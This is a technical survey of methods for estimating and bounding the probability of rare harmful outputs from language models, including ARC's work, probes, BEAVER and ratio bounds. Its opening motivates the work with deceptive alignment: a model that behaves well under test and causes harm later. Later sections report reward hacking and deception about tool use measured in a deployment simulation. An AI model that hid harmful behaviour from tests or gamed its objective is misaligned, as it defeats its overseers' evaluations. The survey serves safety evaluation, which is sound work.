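The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is especially concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during testing so that it can cause harm later. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. In ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), Mark Xu argues that even a model that is very good at recognizing tests will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity to cause harm. If it does so once in a trillion tests, testers will never see it happen. But a harmless model would have to stumble on a complicated harmful plan, which is far less likely still. A rough estimate of the probability of harmful behavior would therefore be enough to tell the two models apart.

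Developers could also train a model to lower the estimated probability of failure. Wu and Hilton point out that with importance sampling, this amounts to finding failures and training against them, which developers already do in adversarial training. Training against an estimate from activations might reduce failures that no search had found.

The SHA-256 example shows why this might be possible. Suppose the shop's model makes a forbidden promise only when the customer's message has one particular hash. Changing one letter of a message scrambles its whole hash, so a near miss is no closer to success than any other message, and splitting works no better than other searches. We can still estimate the probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

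That answer assumes the target code is unrelated to the messages customers send. If the model's builder got the code by hashing "Happy New Year 2032", and one message in a million reads exactly that, the true probability is 10⁻⁶. The code looks equally random in both cases, so you can't tell from the weights alone which case applies.

Xu discusses the same difficulty with logical formulas. Suppose a formula has 100 conditions, each true for seven of the eight possible settings of its three variables. If someone wrote the formula at random, a good estimate of the chance that a random setting satisfies all 100 conditions is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. If a training process selected the formula because many settings satisfy it, this estimate could be far too low. ARC hopes to solve this by building the estimate alongside the model during training, so that the estimate accounts for how training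 selected the weights.

### A detector for catastrophes

Xu imagines an engineering assistant M that suggests an action M(x) for each project description x. A catastrophe detector C judges the action's effect in the world, returning 1 if it would cause large-scale harm. The goal is to estimate how often C(M(x)) = 1. Xu assumes that running C on every action after training would cost too much, so the developer can't use it as a filter.

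Nobody knows how to build a reliable detector. Xu's default plan is to use a weaker model that the developer trusts and give it advantages. It could have more time than M, question M about each part of the plan, run its own experiments, and flag anything it doesn't understand. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) suggests a team of GPT-5 models that investigate each output together.

A detector that catches only a small share of harmful actions would make the estimate too low, but the estimate would still distinguish a deceptive model from a harmless one. The plan fails if the detector can never recognize certain harmful actions and M can identify them, because M can then take only those. It also fails if false alarms on harmless actions are more common than a deceptive model's mistakes, which is the false-positive floor again. ARC has prioritized the estimation problem because it thinks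 progress is more likely to stall there.

In *Competing with sampling*, the estimate relies on structure inside the detector. Suppose C returns 1 only when three conditions hold, each with probability 10⁻⁶. If they are independent, the catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the conditions separately takes about three million samples, compared with about 10¹⁸ for sampling the catastrophe itself. (Three million is a bare minimum, since a million samples have a 37% chance of missing a given condition. A hundred million per condition would bring the relative error down to about 17%.)

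The independence assumption is the weak point. Suppose a forbidden promise requires an old order and an angry customer, each of which occurs once in a thousand messages. If the two are independent, they occur together once in a million messages. But customers with old orders may be angrier than others, which would make the combination more common. The model's weights may not contain this relationship between order age and anger. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) accepts that some facts about inputs, such as how often people ask for homework help, have to come from data.

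### What QLD would need

QLD is an early version of this idea for single tokens. It can search for one interval of acceptable values because the region where the target token has the highest logit is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

In principle, the same approach extends to one exact string if the model always picks its top token. A researcher could append "We will refund you" to each prompt, run the model once, and record the activation before each of the four tokens. The model would write that sentence exactly when all four vectors fall in their tokens' winning regions. In Wu and Hilton's models, the four vectors together contain 2,048 numbers, and the combined region in that larger space is still convex. Wu and Hilton tested only single tokens, so we don't know how well this would work.

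Each wording of a meaning has its own region, defined on the activations for that wording's text. Even if all these regions were in one space, their union would usually not be convex. For example, as one part of the activation increases, the answer might change from a refusal to "We will refund you", back to a refusal, and then to "Your money is on its way". A method that looks for a single interval would miss one of the promises. QLD also chooses its direction by finding the winning point closest to the average activation, so it would favor the wording whose region is closest to that average.

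A more basic obstacle is that a recombined vector can't produce a complete answer for a judge to read. Each vector adds part of one prompt's activation to part of another's. That is enough to score the next token, but to continue writing, the model also needs its earlier layers' activations for the whole prompt, and a recombined vector doesn't belong to any prompt. Random sampling of tokens adds to the problem, because the same starting activation can lead to a promise on one run and a refusal on the next.

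QLD's independence assumption is already a limitation for single tokens. Wu and Hilton calculate how many samples QLD needs when both parts follow normal distributions. For an event with probability 10⁻⁹, it needs about 32,000 samples if the parts contribute equally, 100,000 if one contributes twice as much as the other, and a billion if one contributes everything. When they gave QLD far more samples than usual, its results improved and then leveled off, but still scored worse than importance sampling on their measure. More samples can't correct a false assumption of independence, and the parts of a written answer depend heavily on one another.

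### Modeling the model and the judge together

One possible repair is to stop looking for a region in the tested model's activations and treat the model and judge as one larger network. Xu describes a way to do this without running any input through it:

1. Describe the inputs with a simple distribution, such as a normal distribution with a known mean and covariance.
2. Calculate approximately how the next layer changes that distribution, and replace the result with the closest normal distribution.
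3. Repeat this through every layer of the model and the judge.
4. Read off the probability that the final output is 1.

The final output is the judge's verdict, so the shape of the region no longer matters. But each step discards information about how the network calculated its activations. Suppose the shop's model checks whether an order is recent and promises a refund only if it is. The judge makes the same check, so it never finds a forbidden promise, and the true probability is zero. If half of all orders are recent and the approximation treats the two checks as independent, it multiplies a 50% chance of a promise by a 50% chance that the order is too old, and estimates 25%.

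Xu also doubts that a probability distribution over activations is the right tool. If the distribution includes combinations of activations that no input can produce, the estimate may count failures that can't happen. If it excludes them all, it corresponds to a distribution of real inputs, and the estimate can be above zero only if those inputs include a failure, which the method would then have to find. Xu suggests keeping only summary statistics, which need not come from any possible distribution.

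Written answers make the combined network very deep. A model with 32 layers that writes 200 tokens passes through 6,400 layers before the judge starts reading, with a token chosen at random after every 32. The model also uses the same weights for each token. According to *Competing with sampling*, ARC expects random networks that reuse their weights at each step to be much harder to analyze than the simple networks it has studied.

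### Reading the meaning from a probe

Another possible fix is a probe, a small model that learns to predict something from a larger model's activations. A probe on the activation at the end of the prompt could predict the chance that the answer will contain a forbidden promise. This would replace hundreds of later activations with one vector and one score.

The probe can't predict how the random sampling will turn out. If every message carries the same one-in-a-million risk, even a perfect probe gives 10⁻⁶ for every message, and there is no tail of dangerous prompts to extrapolate from. The probe also needs training data, and with 1,000 sampled answers per message, nearly every measured failure rate would be zero. Training on a more common failure might not help, since the rare one may depend on different features. SCARCE, which takes its score from a judge's activations, needed new measurements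 even for a second style of attack.

Neither repair has yet produced an estimate for a rare meaning. The closest evidence for probes comes from *Beyond Tokens*, in which Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to speed up large reasoning models. A small model drafts each reasoning step, and the system decides whether to keep it by comparing how likely the small and large models each are to express that step's meaning. To train a probe for each model, they sampled 20 possible next steps from the same starting point, grouped them by meaning with Kuhn and colleagues' two-way test, and labeled each step with its group's share of the 20. Each probe predicts that share from the activations in all layers, averaged over the step's tokens.

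On one set of competition mathematics problems, the system solved 89.2% with the probes and 77.5% when random numbers replaced their predictions. Probes trained on science questions did nearly as well on these problems, at 87.5%. This suggests that activations contain information about how likely a meaning is, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment measured solved problems rather than errors in the probabilities. The probes also depend on accurate grouping. When Dong and colleagues assigned 30% of the training samples to the wrong groups, the system solved 71.7% of the problems, fewer than with random numbers.

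The training labels range only from 0.05 to 1, because every step belongs to its own group, which makes its label at least 1 in 20. The training objective, squared error, also barely penalizes the probe for confusing small probabilities. Predicting 0.001 when the truth is 10⁻⁶ adds about 10⁻⁶ to the error, while predicting 0.90 when the truth is 0.95 adds 0.0025. Training on the logarithm of the probability would fix that, but the labels would have to come from a method that can already estimate rare failures.

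The probe also reads a step that some model has already written. To use it for refunds, the shop would have to supply a forbidden promise and have the probe estimate how likely the model is to express the same meaning. The model wouldn't need to have produced that promise itself, but the two-way test would leave out promises with a slightly different meaning.

### Estimates without running the network

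ARC's newest results come from much simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of fully connected layers with no attention. The weights are random, as they are before training, and the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution instead of text. As in Xu's proposal, the method passes a description of the activations from layer to layer. Besides the mean and covariance, it tracks higher-order cumulants, which are statistics that measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution.

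The rare-event test used networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, and the event was one unit's value exceeding 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples require, the method estimated probabilities near 2 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative error below 30%. Ordinary sampling would need about six million samples to match that accuracy. The method beat every alternative tested down to probabilities of roughly 2 × 10⁻⁸. These comparisons measure computation in arithmetic operations, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) notes that the current program often takes longer to run than sampling.

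This is good evidence that estimating a rare event doesn't always require an example of it. But a single value crossing a threshold is an even simpler event than one token scoring higher than 48,261 others, and the method's guarantees cover only random weights. Training can make particular higher-order patterns important, and the method may not track those. ARC hopes to give the method extra information, which it calls advice, that identifies these patterns. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, as of June 2026 ARC did not fully understand how to do this for even one non-trivial problem and had spent little time on realistic inputs.

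ARC has also started a contest to improve these estimates, again for random networks. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that nobody can yet analyze GPT-5.6's internal workings well enough to predict how often it solves simple mathematics problems. That rate is high and easy to measure by sampling. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

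## Which guarantees hold for meanings?

Most of the estimates described so far can be wrong by a large factor without any sign of the error. A guarantee is stronger because it sets an upper or lower bound on the failure probability, either with certainty or with a stated level of confidence. Some guarantees work equally well for one string and for a meaning with a million wordings, but others become useless for a meaning because they limit the probability of each wording but not their total.

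### Counting clean samples

The simplest guarantee comes from naive sampling. Suppose a judge finds no forbidden refund promise in n answers from the shop's model. The largest failure probability p that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean sample is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

This is a 95% upper limit on the failure probability, so three million clean answers give a limit of one in a million. The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the rule to samples that contain failures. Its upper limit is the largest failure probability that would still give a 5% chance of seeing at most the observed number of failures. For n answers, the limit is about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 17/n after ten.

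The limit holds however many wordings the promise has, because naive sampling only counts verdicts. It rises slightly with the number of kinds of failure checked. If a developer checks the same clean sample for 20 kinds and wants all 20 limits to hold together with 95% confidence, the limit for each is about 6/n. For 1,000 kinds it is 9.9/n. The developer also has to define the failures before reading the answers, because redefining them afterwards can make a sample look clean.

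Judging three million answers costs about $300 at a hundredth of a cent per verdict. Testing a limit of one in a billion would cost about $300,000. A model that meets the limit can still fail the test. If its true rate of flagged answers is one in two million, the judge will flag none in a sample of three million only 22% of the time. The guarantee also applies to the judge's verdicts rather than to the meaning itself, so it doesn't cover promises that the judge misses.

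The limit also applies only to the distribution that produced the sample. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to get close to real use. They took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next answer. A judge model then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. One preregistered hypothesis was that no new kind of misbehavior would occur at a rate of about 0.003% or more. By the 3/n rule, a sample of 100,000 conversations with no such misbehavior would give that limit.

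The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (gaming the training objective instead of doing the task). The simulated rate was 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, since even two failures in 100,000 conversations would give an upper confidence limit of only 6.3 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that depend on outside data. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error for this model would have been about 2.5-fold. A confidence interval does not account for such differences, because it describes only the simulated conversations.

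### Adding up the wordings found

Adding up the probabilities of known wordings also gives a lower bound on the probability of a meaning. This bound is certain because it involves no sampling error, but it is hard to find wordings with enough probability to make it useful.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for them in the tree of possible answers, where each branch is a next token with its probability. Their method works as follows:

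1. Collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model, and take the difference between their average activations as a "harmful direction".
2. Score each partial answer by its probability, multiplied by a measure of how closely its activations point in that direction.
3. Extend the partial answer with the highest score by each of its 10 or 20 likeliest next tokens.
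4. When the judge finds a partial answer harmful, add its probability to the total and stop exploring that branch.

Half the computation goes to this search, and the other half goes to continuing the most promising partial answers with their most likely tokens. A poorly chosen direction wastes computation but can't make the bound false, because the judge has checked every branch counted in the total.

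In the experiments below, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. Each method could generate 1,000 tokens, and the model sampled from its 20 most likely tokens at each step.

| Model and request | Harmful share of samples | Lower bound from counting | Lower bound from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive | 0 | 0 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ingredients of an explosive | 0 | 0 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
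| Llama-3.1-8B, ingredients of an explosive | 0 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ways to rob a bank | 2.5% | 0.06% | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tools for breaking into Wi-Fi | 10% | 2.7% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the first three rows, the search proves that a harmful answer is possible even though a small sample contains none. The last two rows show that the search's lower bound can be a poor estimate of the probability. For the Wi-Fi request, counting gives a lower bound (with 95% confidence) nearly 50 trillion times as high as the search's. One likely reason is that the harmful answers begin with long disclaimers before naming a tool. Each branch in the search's total then includes only one exact wording of the disclaimer, so the bound is too low, as it is for a single fixed sentence.

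Each bound also holds only for particular sampling settings. For Llama-3.1-8B and the explosive, the bound was 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ with 10 candidate tokens at each step and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ with 20.

Dividing an importance sampling estimate by 20 also gives a lower bound, with 95% confidence. The estimates are never negative and their average equals the true probability, so at most 5% of runs can give an estimate 20 or more times the true value. There is no matching upper bound, because a run can miss the wordings that account for most of the probability.

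### When a harmful beginning stays harmful

The search by Nazeri and colleagues stops at the first harmful word and counts every continuation as harmful. This is valid only if every answer with a harmful beginning is itself harmful. A definition of harm based on a list of forbidden words meets this condition, since later text can't remove a word.

For many meanings, later text can undo what earlier text established. An answer can state a falsehood and then retract it, or repeat a dangerous claim in order to call it a myth. A program can contain a flaw that a later line repairs. Suppose the model begins an answer with "We will refund you" with probability 10⁻⁵, and nine times in ten adds "if you ordered within the last thirty days", which is the shop's actual policy. If the version without the condition is the only forbidden promise it ever makes, the true probability of a forbidden promise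 is 10⁻⁶. A search that stops after the fourth word gives a "lower bound" of 10⁻⁵, ten times the true value. This problem is often avoided when the search looks for effects in the world, because later text often can't undo them. For example, an apology at the end of the answer doesn't return money that has already left the shop's account.

The developer can restore the guarantee in two ways. The first is to judge only complete answers during the search. This is always valid but lowers the bound, because the probability of one opening is spread over all its continuations. The second is to change the event to "promises a forbidden refund at any point". The condition then holds by definition, but the event also includes promises that the model immediately takes back.

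### Why upper bounds are harder

An upper bound has to count all the probability of unexamined text as harmful until someone shows otherwise. Showing this takes a lot of work because, for almost every kind of failure, an answer that begins harmlessly can still become harmful. For example, "We can't refund you" can still end in a promise. A search can sometimes stop after four words if the text is already harmful, but it normally has to reach the end of an answer to establish that it is harmless.

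Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute bounds on both sides. Their program, BEAVER, always picks the most probable piece of text it hasn't dealt with. If the text is a complete answer, the judge classifies it. Otherwise one pass through the model gives the probabilities of all its next tokens. At any moment,

harmful probability found ≤ P(E | x) ≤ harmful probability found + unresolved probability.

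In BEAVER's worked example, a model writes a command to list the files in a folder, and the forbidden commands include those that delete files. After eight passes, BEAVER has classified 58% of the probability as safe and 9% as forbidden. The other 33% is unresolved, so the probability of a forbidden command lies between 9% and 42%.

BEAVER stops when every unresolved text has a probability below a chosen tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one partial answer per pass can reach a given tolerance in fewer passes. But the tolerance limits each text separately, and the texts below it can still add up to a lot. These are averages for Qwen3-4B on 300 prompts per task, with answers of up to 32 tokens:

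| Tolerance for each text | Unresolved total, insecure code | Passes per prompt | Unresolved total, toxicity | Passes per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 39% | 219 | 27% | 82 |
| 10⁻³ | 25% | 1,161 | 22% | 561 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 15% | 6,126 | 18% | 4,068 |

On the coding task, each tenfold reduction in the tolerance takes about five times as many passes and removes less than 40% of the unresolved probability. At that rate, reducing the unresolved probability to one in a million would take around 10²² passes per prompt. BEAVER also drops very unlikely tokens to save time and memory, and adds their probability to the upper bound, where further search can't remove it. In the main experiments, the probability of the dropped tokens averaged about 2% for both code and toxicity.

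BEAVER's results depend heavily on the event. It did best on leaked email addresses, where an answer failed if it contained one of 3,294 addresses from Enron's published emails. Those answers had at most 16 tokens and few plausible variants, and the average unresolved probability was at most 4.3% for each model after 15 to 26 passes. The insecure-code test used pattern-matching rules to judge answers, and the toxicity test used a classifier. An answer failed the toxicity test if any beginning of it scored at least 0.5, which builds the second repair described above into the definition of the event.

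Harmless meanings also have many wordings, which is a problem for upper bounds in particular. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested models that reason before they answer. In 301 cases on the toxicity task, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's reasoning ended in a decision to refuse, but BEAVER could certify only one of the answers as safe. The refusals had so many phrasings that most of their probability fell below the tolerance. The model may well have been safe in nearly all 301 cases, but proving this would have required resolving far more of the refusals.

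"Safe" here means a failure probability of at most 10%, a very loose limit for rare failures. Counting can establish the same limit at 95% confidence from 29 samples without a failure, which takes at most 928 passes for 32-token answers. BEAVER used 538 on average for toxicity, and left between 18 and 133 of the 300 prompts undecided, depending on the model. Its advantage over counting is more the certainty of its result than the passes it saves. The paper reports that BEAVER certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a sampling method did, but that method added up the probabilities of the distinct answers it sampled, which is much less efficient than counting. With the same budget per prompt, BEAVER also certified more prompts as risky than the search by Nazeri and colleagues, which can't certify any prompt as safe.

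### From one prompt to many

Each BEAVER bound covers a single prompt, so Wadhwa and colleagues used random sampling to cover a collection of prompts. For each task, they paired ordinary requests with manipulative instructions to make between 4,096 and 10,000 prompts, then drew 300 at random. They used BEAVER to certify which of these were risky, meaning that they fail more than 10% of the time, and the Clopper–Pearson interval to extend the result to the whole collection. For Llama-3.3-70B, BEAVER certified 151 of the 300 email prompts as risky, which implies with 95% confidence that at least 44.5% of all the email prompts are risky.

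The interval counts undecided prompts as not risky, so the true risky share could exceed its upper end of 56.1%. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 54 of Qwen3-4B's prompts as risky and left 104 undecided, so the true number in the sample could be anywhere from 54 to 158. The guarantee also applies only to the collection. If an attacker writes a new kind of instruction, it comes from a different distribution, just as the real tools differed from the simulated ones at OpenAI.

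### Checking only the likely text

Model checking is an established way to compute whether a system can reach a certain state, and with what probability. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies it to short generated texts. At each step, the paper's program, LLMChecker, keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold α or there are k of them. It sends all other tokens to a single dead-end state. A standard model checker then computes the probability of reaching text with a given property.

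The properties included gendered words, positive or negative sentiment, reading ease, and similarity to the opening of the novel *Lolita*. A query can test whether a property holds at some point, at every point, or at the last step. Gross and colleagues used the last-step form for similarity to *Lolita*. This form would also suit promises that a model can retract later in its output, because only the finished text counts.

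LLMChecker's results are exact for the tokens it keeps, but the tokens it drops can hold a lot of probability. It computed a 33% probability that Gemma-7B would come close to the novel's next words, using a tree five tokens deep with α at 0.9. If the limit of k tokens never applies, that tree is guaranteed to hold at least 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the probability. The missing 41% could all be close matches, so the true figure could be as high as 74%. In the test for gendered words, α was 0.8, so the tree might hold as little as 33% of the probability. LLMChecker computed a probability of 0.0000 that Llama-2-7B would lean toward female terms, but that figure could leave out up to two thirds of the model's possible outputs, by probability.

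Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, use the same kind of tree for a real semantic event, harmful text. A judge model decides whether the text at the end of each branch is harmful. When the four tested models always chose their most likely next token, none gave a harmful answer to any of 100 harmful requests. Using the tree, Kapoor et al. put the probability of harmful text at 21% for Mistral-7B and at 0.4% or less for the other three.

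These figures are lower bounds on the probability of a harmful verdict, because the discarded text counts as not harmful. But the verdict covers only the first eight tokens of an answer, with at most two options for each token. That is long enough for "Sure, here is how you can" but too short for the instructions. If the model then refuses, the harmful-beginning condition fails, and the figure is no longer a lower bound for complete answers.

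### A limit on each string or on the ratio

A developer might build in a guarantee that limits the probability of each string, or one that limits the total probability of all strings with a given meaning. Suppose the developer proves the first kind, that no single wording of a forbidden refund promise has a probability above 10⁻¹². That is an excellent guarantee for one string. But two choices of words at each of 50 places already give about 10¹⁵ wordings, and their caps add up to about 1,000. Since no probability can exceed 1, the caps don't limit the chance that the model makes the promise in some wording.

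The second kind compares the model with a reference model g, which is known to be safer. It is a ratio bound:

p(y) ≤ 2ᵏ × g(y) for every text y.

Adding up both sides over all the wordings of an event E gives

P(E) = Σ p(y) ≤ 2ᵏ × Σ g(y) = 2ᵏ × G(E).

The bound is the same whether g spreads G(E) over one text or 10¹⁵, because only the sum matters. With k = 10 and G(E) = 10⁻⁹, the probability of a promise is at most 1,024 × 10⁻⁹, or about one in a million. The inequality holds for every event, and nobody has to list the wordings to use it.

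The inequality has to hold for every text, and limiting the ratio on average isn't enough. Suppose the reference model makes a forbidden promise with probability 10⁻⁹, the shop's model makes it with probability 10⁻⁴, and the two are otherwise alike. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio, is then only about 0.0015 bits, although the promise is 100,000 times more common. Sampling can't establish the inequality, because the texts that break it may be too rare to appear, so it has to follow from how the developer builds the model.

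The harder part is bounding G(E). Showing by counting that G(E) is at most 10⁻⁹ would take three billion clean samples from the reference model, a thousand times as many as testing the shop's model directly. A ratio bound is therefore useful mainly when there is another reason to believe that G(E) is tiny.

### Copying by accident

Copyright provides such a reason. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model with a "safe" one trained without a particular copyrighted work. They call a model near access-free if, for every protected work, its output distribution is within k bits of the corresponding safe model's. Under the strictest of their measures of difference, this is the ratio bound. Their proof sums this bound over all outputs substantially similar to the work, which are far too many to list.

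To get safe models, Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two so that each protected work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. They then use both models to restrict a third. The safe model for a given work is the one that was not trained on it, so its chance of reproducing a long text is usually negligible. One exception is when a user pastes the work into the prompt and asks for a copy, which the safe model will then produce. In that case G(E) is close to 1 and the bound gives no protection. They consider this reasonable because the copying has nothing to do with the training data.

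*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy *near access-freeness*, a copyright safeguard, and still enable verbatim copying. For any single prompt, copying can be likely under the ratio bound only if the safe model's own chance of copying is at least about 2⁻ᵏ, so the guarantee depends on how unlikely the safe model is to copy.

Vyas and colleagues also prove a version for the average ratio. It requires the logarithm of the ratio to stay close to its average except with some small probability δ, and it adds δ to the bound on P(E). The bound can therefore show that a failure is rarer than one in a million only if δ is also below one in a million.

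A refund promise is a much less favorable case than a copied novel. Leaving every forbidden promise out of the training data wouldn't make G(E) negligible, because a model can put together a new promise from ordinary words. It may take only a few unlikely choices to write any one of 10¹⁵ promises, whereas writing a particular long text by accident takes hundreds in a row.

### Answers outside a topic

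Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, adapt the idea to keep a chatbot on its subject, for example so that a health assistant doesn't help with tax fraud. Their reference is a small "guide" model trained only on text about the subject. The main model L proposes an answer of N tokens, and the system accepts it only if

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y).

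After T rejected proposals, the system declines to answer. Each accepted answer therefore has a probability of at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). The guide doesn't take the prompt as input, so this limit holds for every prompt, including attacks nobody has invented yet, a guarantee that counting can't provide.

Emde and colleagues, however, certify the largest of these limits over a list of forbidden answers, which caps the probability of each string separately. They point out that adding up the limits over all forbidden answers is intractable, because nobody can describe the set precisely or list its members. They suggest a cap of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that gets ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. That service handles about 315 million requests a year, so the cap does keep any one answer below that rate. But with 1,000 answers on the list, the caps allow up to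 315 forbidden answers a year in total, and the real set is far larger than any list.

In their medical test, capping the probability of every answer in the forbidden dataset at 10⁻⁵ meant rejecting 15% of legitimate answers. On a benchmark of medical questions, this cap lowered the share of questions with a correct, accepted answer from 73.4% to 66.7%, and a cap of 10⁻¹⁰ lowered it to 47.7%. Even with the stricter cap, the bounds for a set of 10¹⁰ wordings add up to 1, which puts no limit on the set's total probability.

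The inequality bounds a ratio, so it can be summed over a set of answers, but the allowed ratio grows with length. Emde and colleagues chose this because a fixed limit would reject long legitimate answers. In their illustration, the main model gives each token of a legitimate answer twice the probability that the guide does, so a fixed limit of 10 bits would reject every such answer longer than ten tokens. With one bit per token, the allowed ratio for a 100-token answer is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. For the bound to keep the total probability of forbidden answers of that length below one in a million, the guide's total probability for them would have to be below 10⁻³⁶.

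A guide model might come close to that for tax fraud, which has little in common with medical text, but it wouldn't for a forbidden refund promise, which is within the shop's subject. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that a guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. A guide trained on the shop's correspondence would give "We will refund you" about the same probability as "We can't refund you". It also wouldn't have access to the order's age, which determines whether the promise is forbidden.

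## How can an estimate for a rare meaning be tested?

When an estimator has no useful guarantee, the main way to test it is to run it on events whose probabilities are already known. These known probabilities go down to 10⁻⁹ for single tokens, but mostly only to about 10⁻⁴ for judged meanings.

### How far brute force reaches

Each of Wu and Hilton's token checks took one forward pass. A judged answer takes one pass per token plus a verdict, and it counts toward only one event on one prompt. Yang and colleagues calculate that it takes about 10¹¹ answers to measure a probability of 10⁻⁹ by counting with a relative standard error of 10%. At a hundredth of a cent per verdict, judging that many answers would cost $10 million.

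| Test | Event | Source of the reference values | Roughly the smallest probability they confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | One top-scoring token | 4.3 billion prompts | 10⁻⁹ |
| Dorman and colleagues | Very hard-to-read text | 4.2 million completions | 10⁻⁶ |
| Liu and colleagues | A toxic story | About a million stories | 10⁻⁵ |
| Angell and colleagues | A harmful answer | 10,000 answers per request | 10⁻⁴ |

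If the true failure rate is 10⁻⁴, a sample of 10,000 answers contains one failure on average. Seeing exactly one gives a 95% interval from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, whose ends differ by a factor of more than 200. Seeing none gives only an upper bound of about 3 × 10⁻⁴.

Angell and colleagues list importance sampling estimates for two harmful requests on three models. Of the six estimates for the original requests, only one, 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, is large enough for their brute-force check to confirm. Another is zero, and the other four range from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ down to 5 × 10⁻¹². At that last rate, there would be one failure in every 200 billion answers on average. Ten thousand answers without a failure would also be consistent with a rate 60 million times higher.

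If the estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² came from 1,000 samples, the weights of the harmful answers among them add up to 5 × 10⁻⁹. The proposal was therefore at least 200 million times as likely to write each of those answers as Phi-4, the model under test. We can't tell from the estimate alone whether Phi-4 almost never answers that request harmfully, or whether the proposal produced harmful answers that Phi-4 wouldn't write and missed the ones it would.

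The comparison with brute force leaves out requests that had no failures in 10,000 answers. Judging by the shares of requests that drew a harmful answer, that is about 228 of the 313 requests for Phi-4 and 257 for Olmo-3-7B. Leaving them out can make a good estimator look bad. A request with a true rate of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of staying in the comparison, and if it does, its measured rate is at least ten times too high, so an accurate estimate would look too low. The comparison can also miss a bad estimate. Suppose importance sampling gave 10⁻² for a request with no failures. That estimate would be wrong, because a rate of 10⁻² produces about 100 failures in 10,000 answers, but the comparison would miss the error because it drops the request.

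Prompts with no observed failures can still differ a lot in how likely they are to fail. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) sampled five answers from Qwen 2.5 7B for each of 5,694 test prompts. Of the 4,923 prompts with no failure, 790 produced at least one in a separate run of 150 answers. The overall rate of unsafe answers hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%. A classifier trained on the five-answer results could partly predict which prompts would fail. The 10% of prompts it ranked as riskiest contained a quarter of the 790. A developer could use such a ranking to decide which prompts most merit extra brute-force sampling.

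A better test would keep the requests without failures and pool them. For Phi-4, this means drawing 10,000 new answers for each of the 228 requests, or 2.28 million in all. The old answers can't be reused, because they determined which requests belong to the group. If the estimates for these requests average 10⁻⁶, we should expect about two failures in total, and finding twenty would show that the estimates are too low on average. Judging the answers would cost about $230. The pooled test could check rates about a hundred times lower than the test on single requests can, but it would check only the average of the estimates.

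Even when there are enough failures to count, brute force measures only how often an automatic judge labels an answer as a failure. In Broadwater and Broadwater's study, one of the researchers rated 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with 80% of them. The researcher disagreed with about 19% of the judge's failure labels. An estimator and a brute-force reference that use the same judge share its mistakes, so close agreement between them doesn't show that either has the right probability for the meaning.

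### Right on average, usually too low

Importance sampling is right on average, but when a proposal misses wordings, nearly every run can be far too low.

Suppose the shop's model makes a forbidden promise with probability 10⁻⁶. A proposal produces such promises in half its samples, but almost always in wordings that account for only 0.1% of the 10⁻⁶. It produces the wordings that account for the other 99.9% once in a billion samples. If the wordings it usually produces all have the same weight, 2 × 10⁻⁹, a run of 10,000 samples gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁹ with a reported relative standard error of 1%, although the true probability is a thousand times higher.

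About one run in 100,000 contains one of the neglected wordings. That wording has a weight of about 999, so the run gives an estimate of about 0.1, which is 100,000 times too high. A developer who does a thousand runs will probably never see such a run.

Liu and colleagues saw something similar in a deliberately poor version of their own method. The method sorts partial answers into groups and then copies the promising ones, and they prove that it is unbiased however it forms the groups. The poor version formed them at random. Its average estimate for toxic stories was 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, compared with a reference value of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, but 91% of the runs gave zero and the rest averaged about 20 times the reference value.

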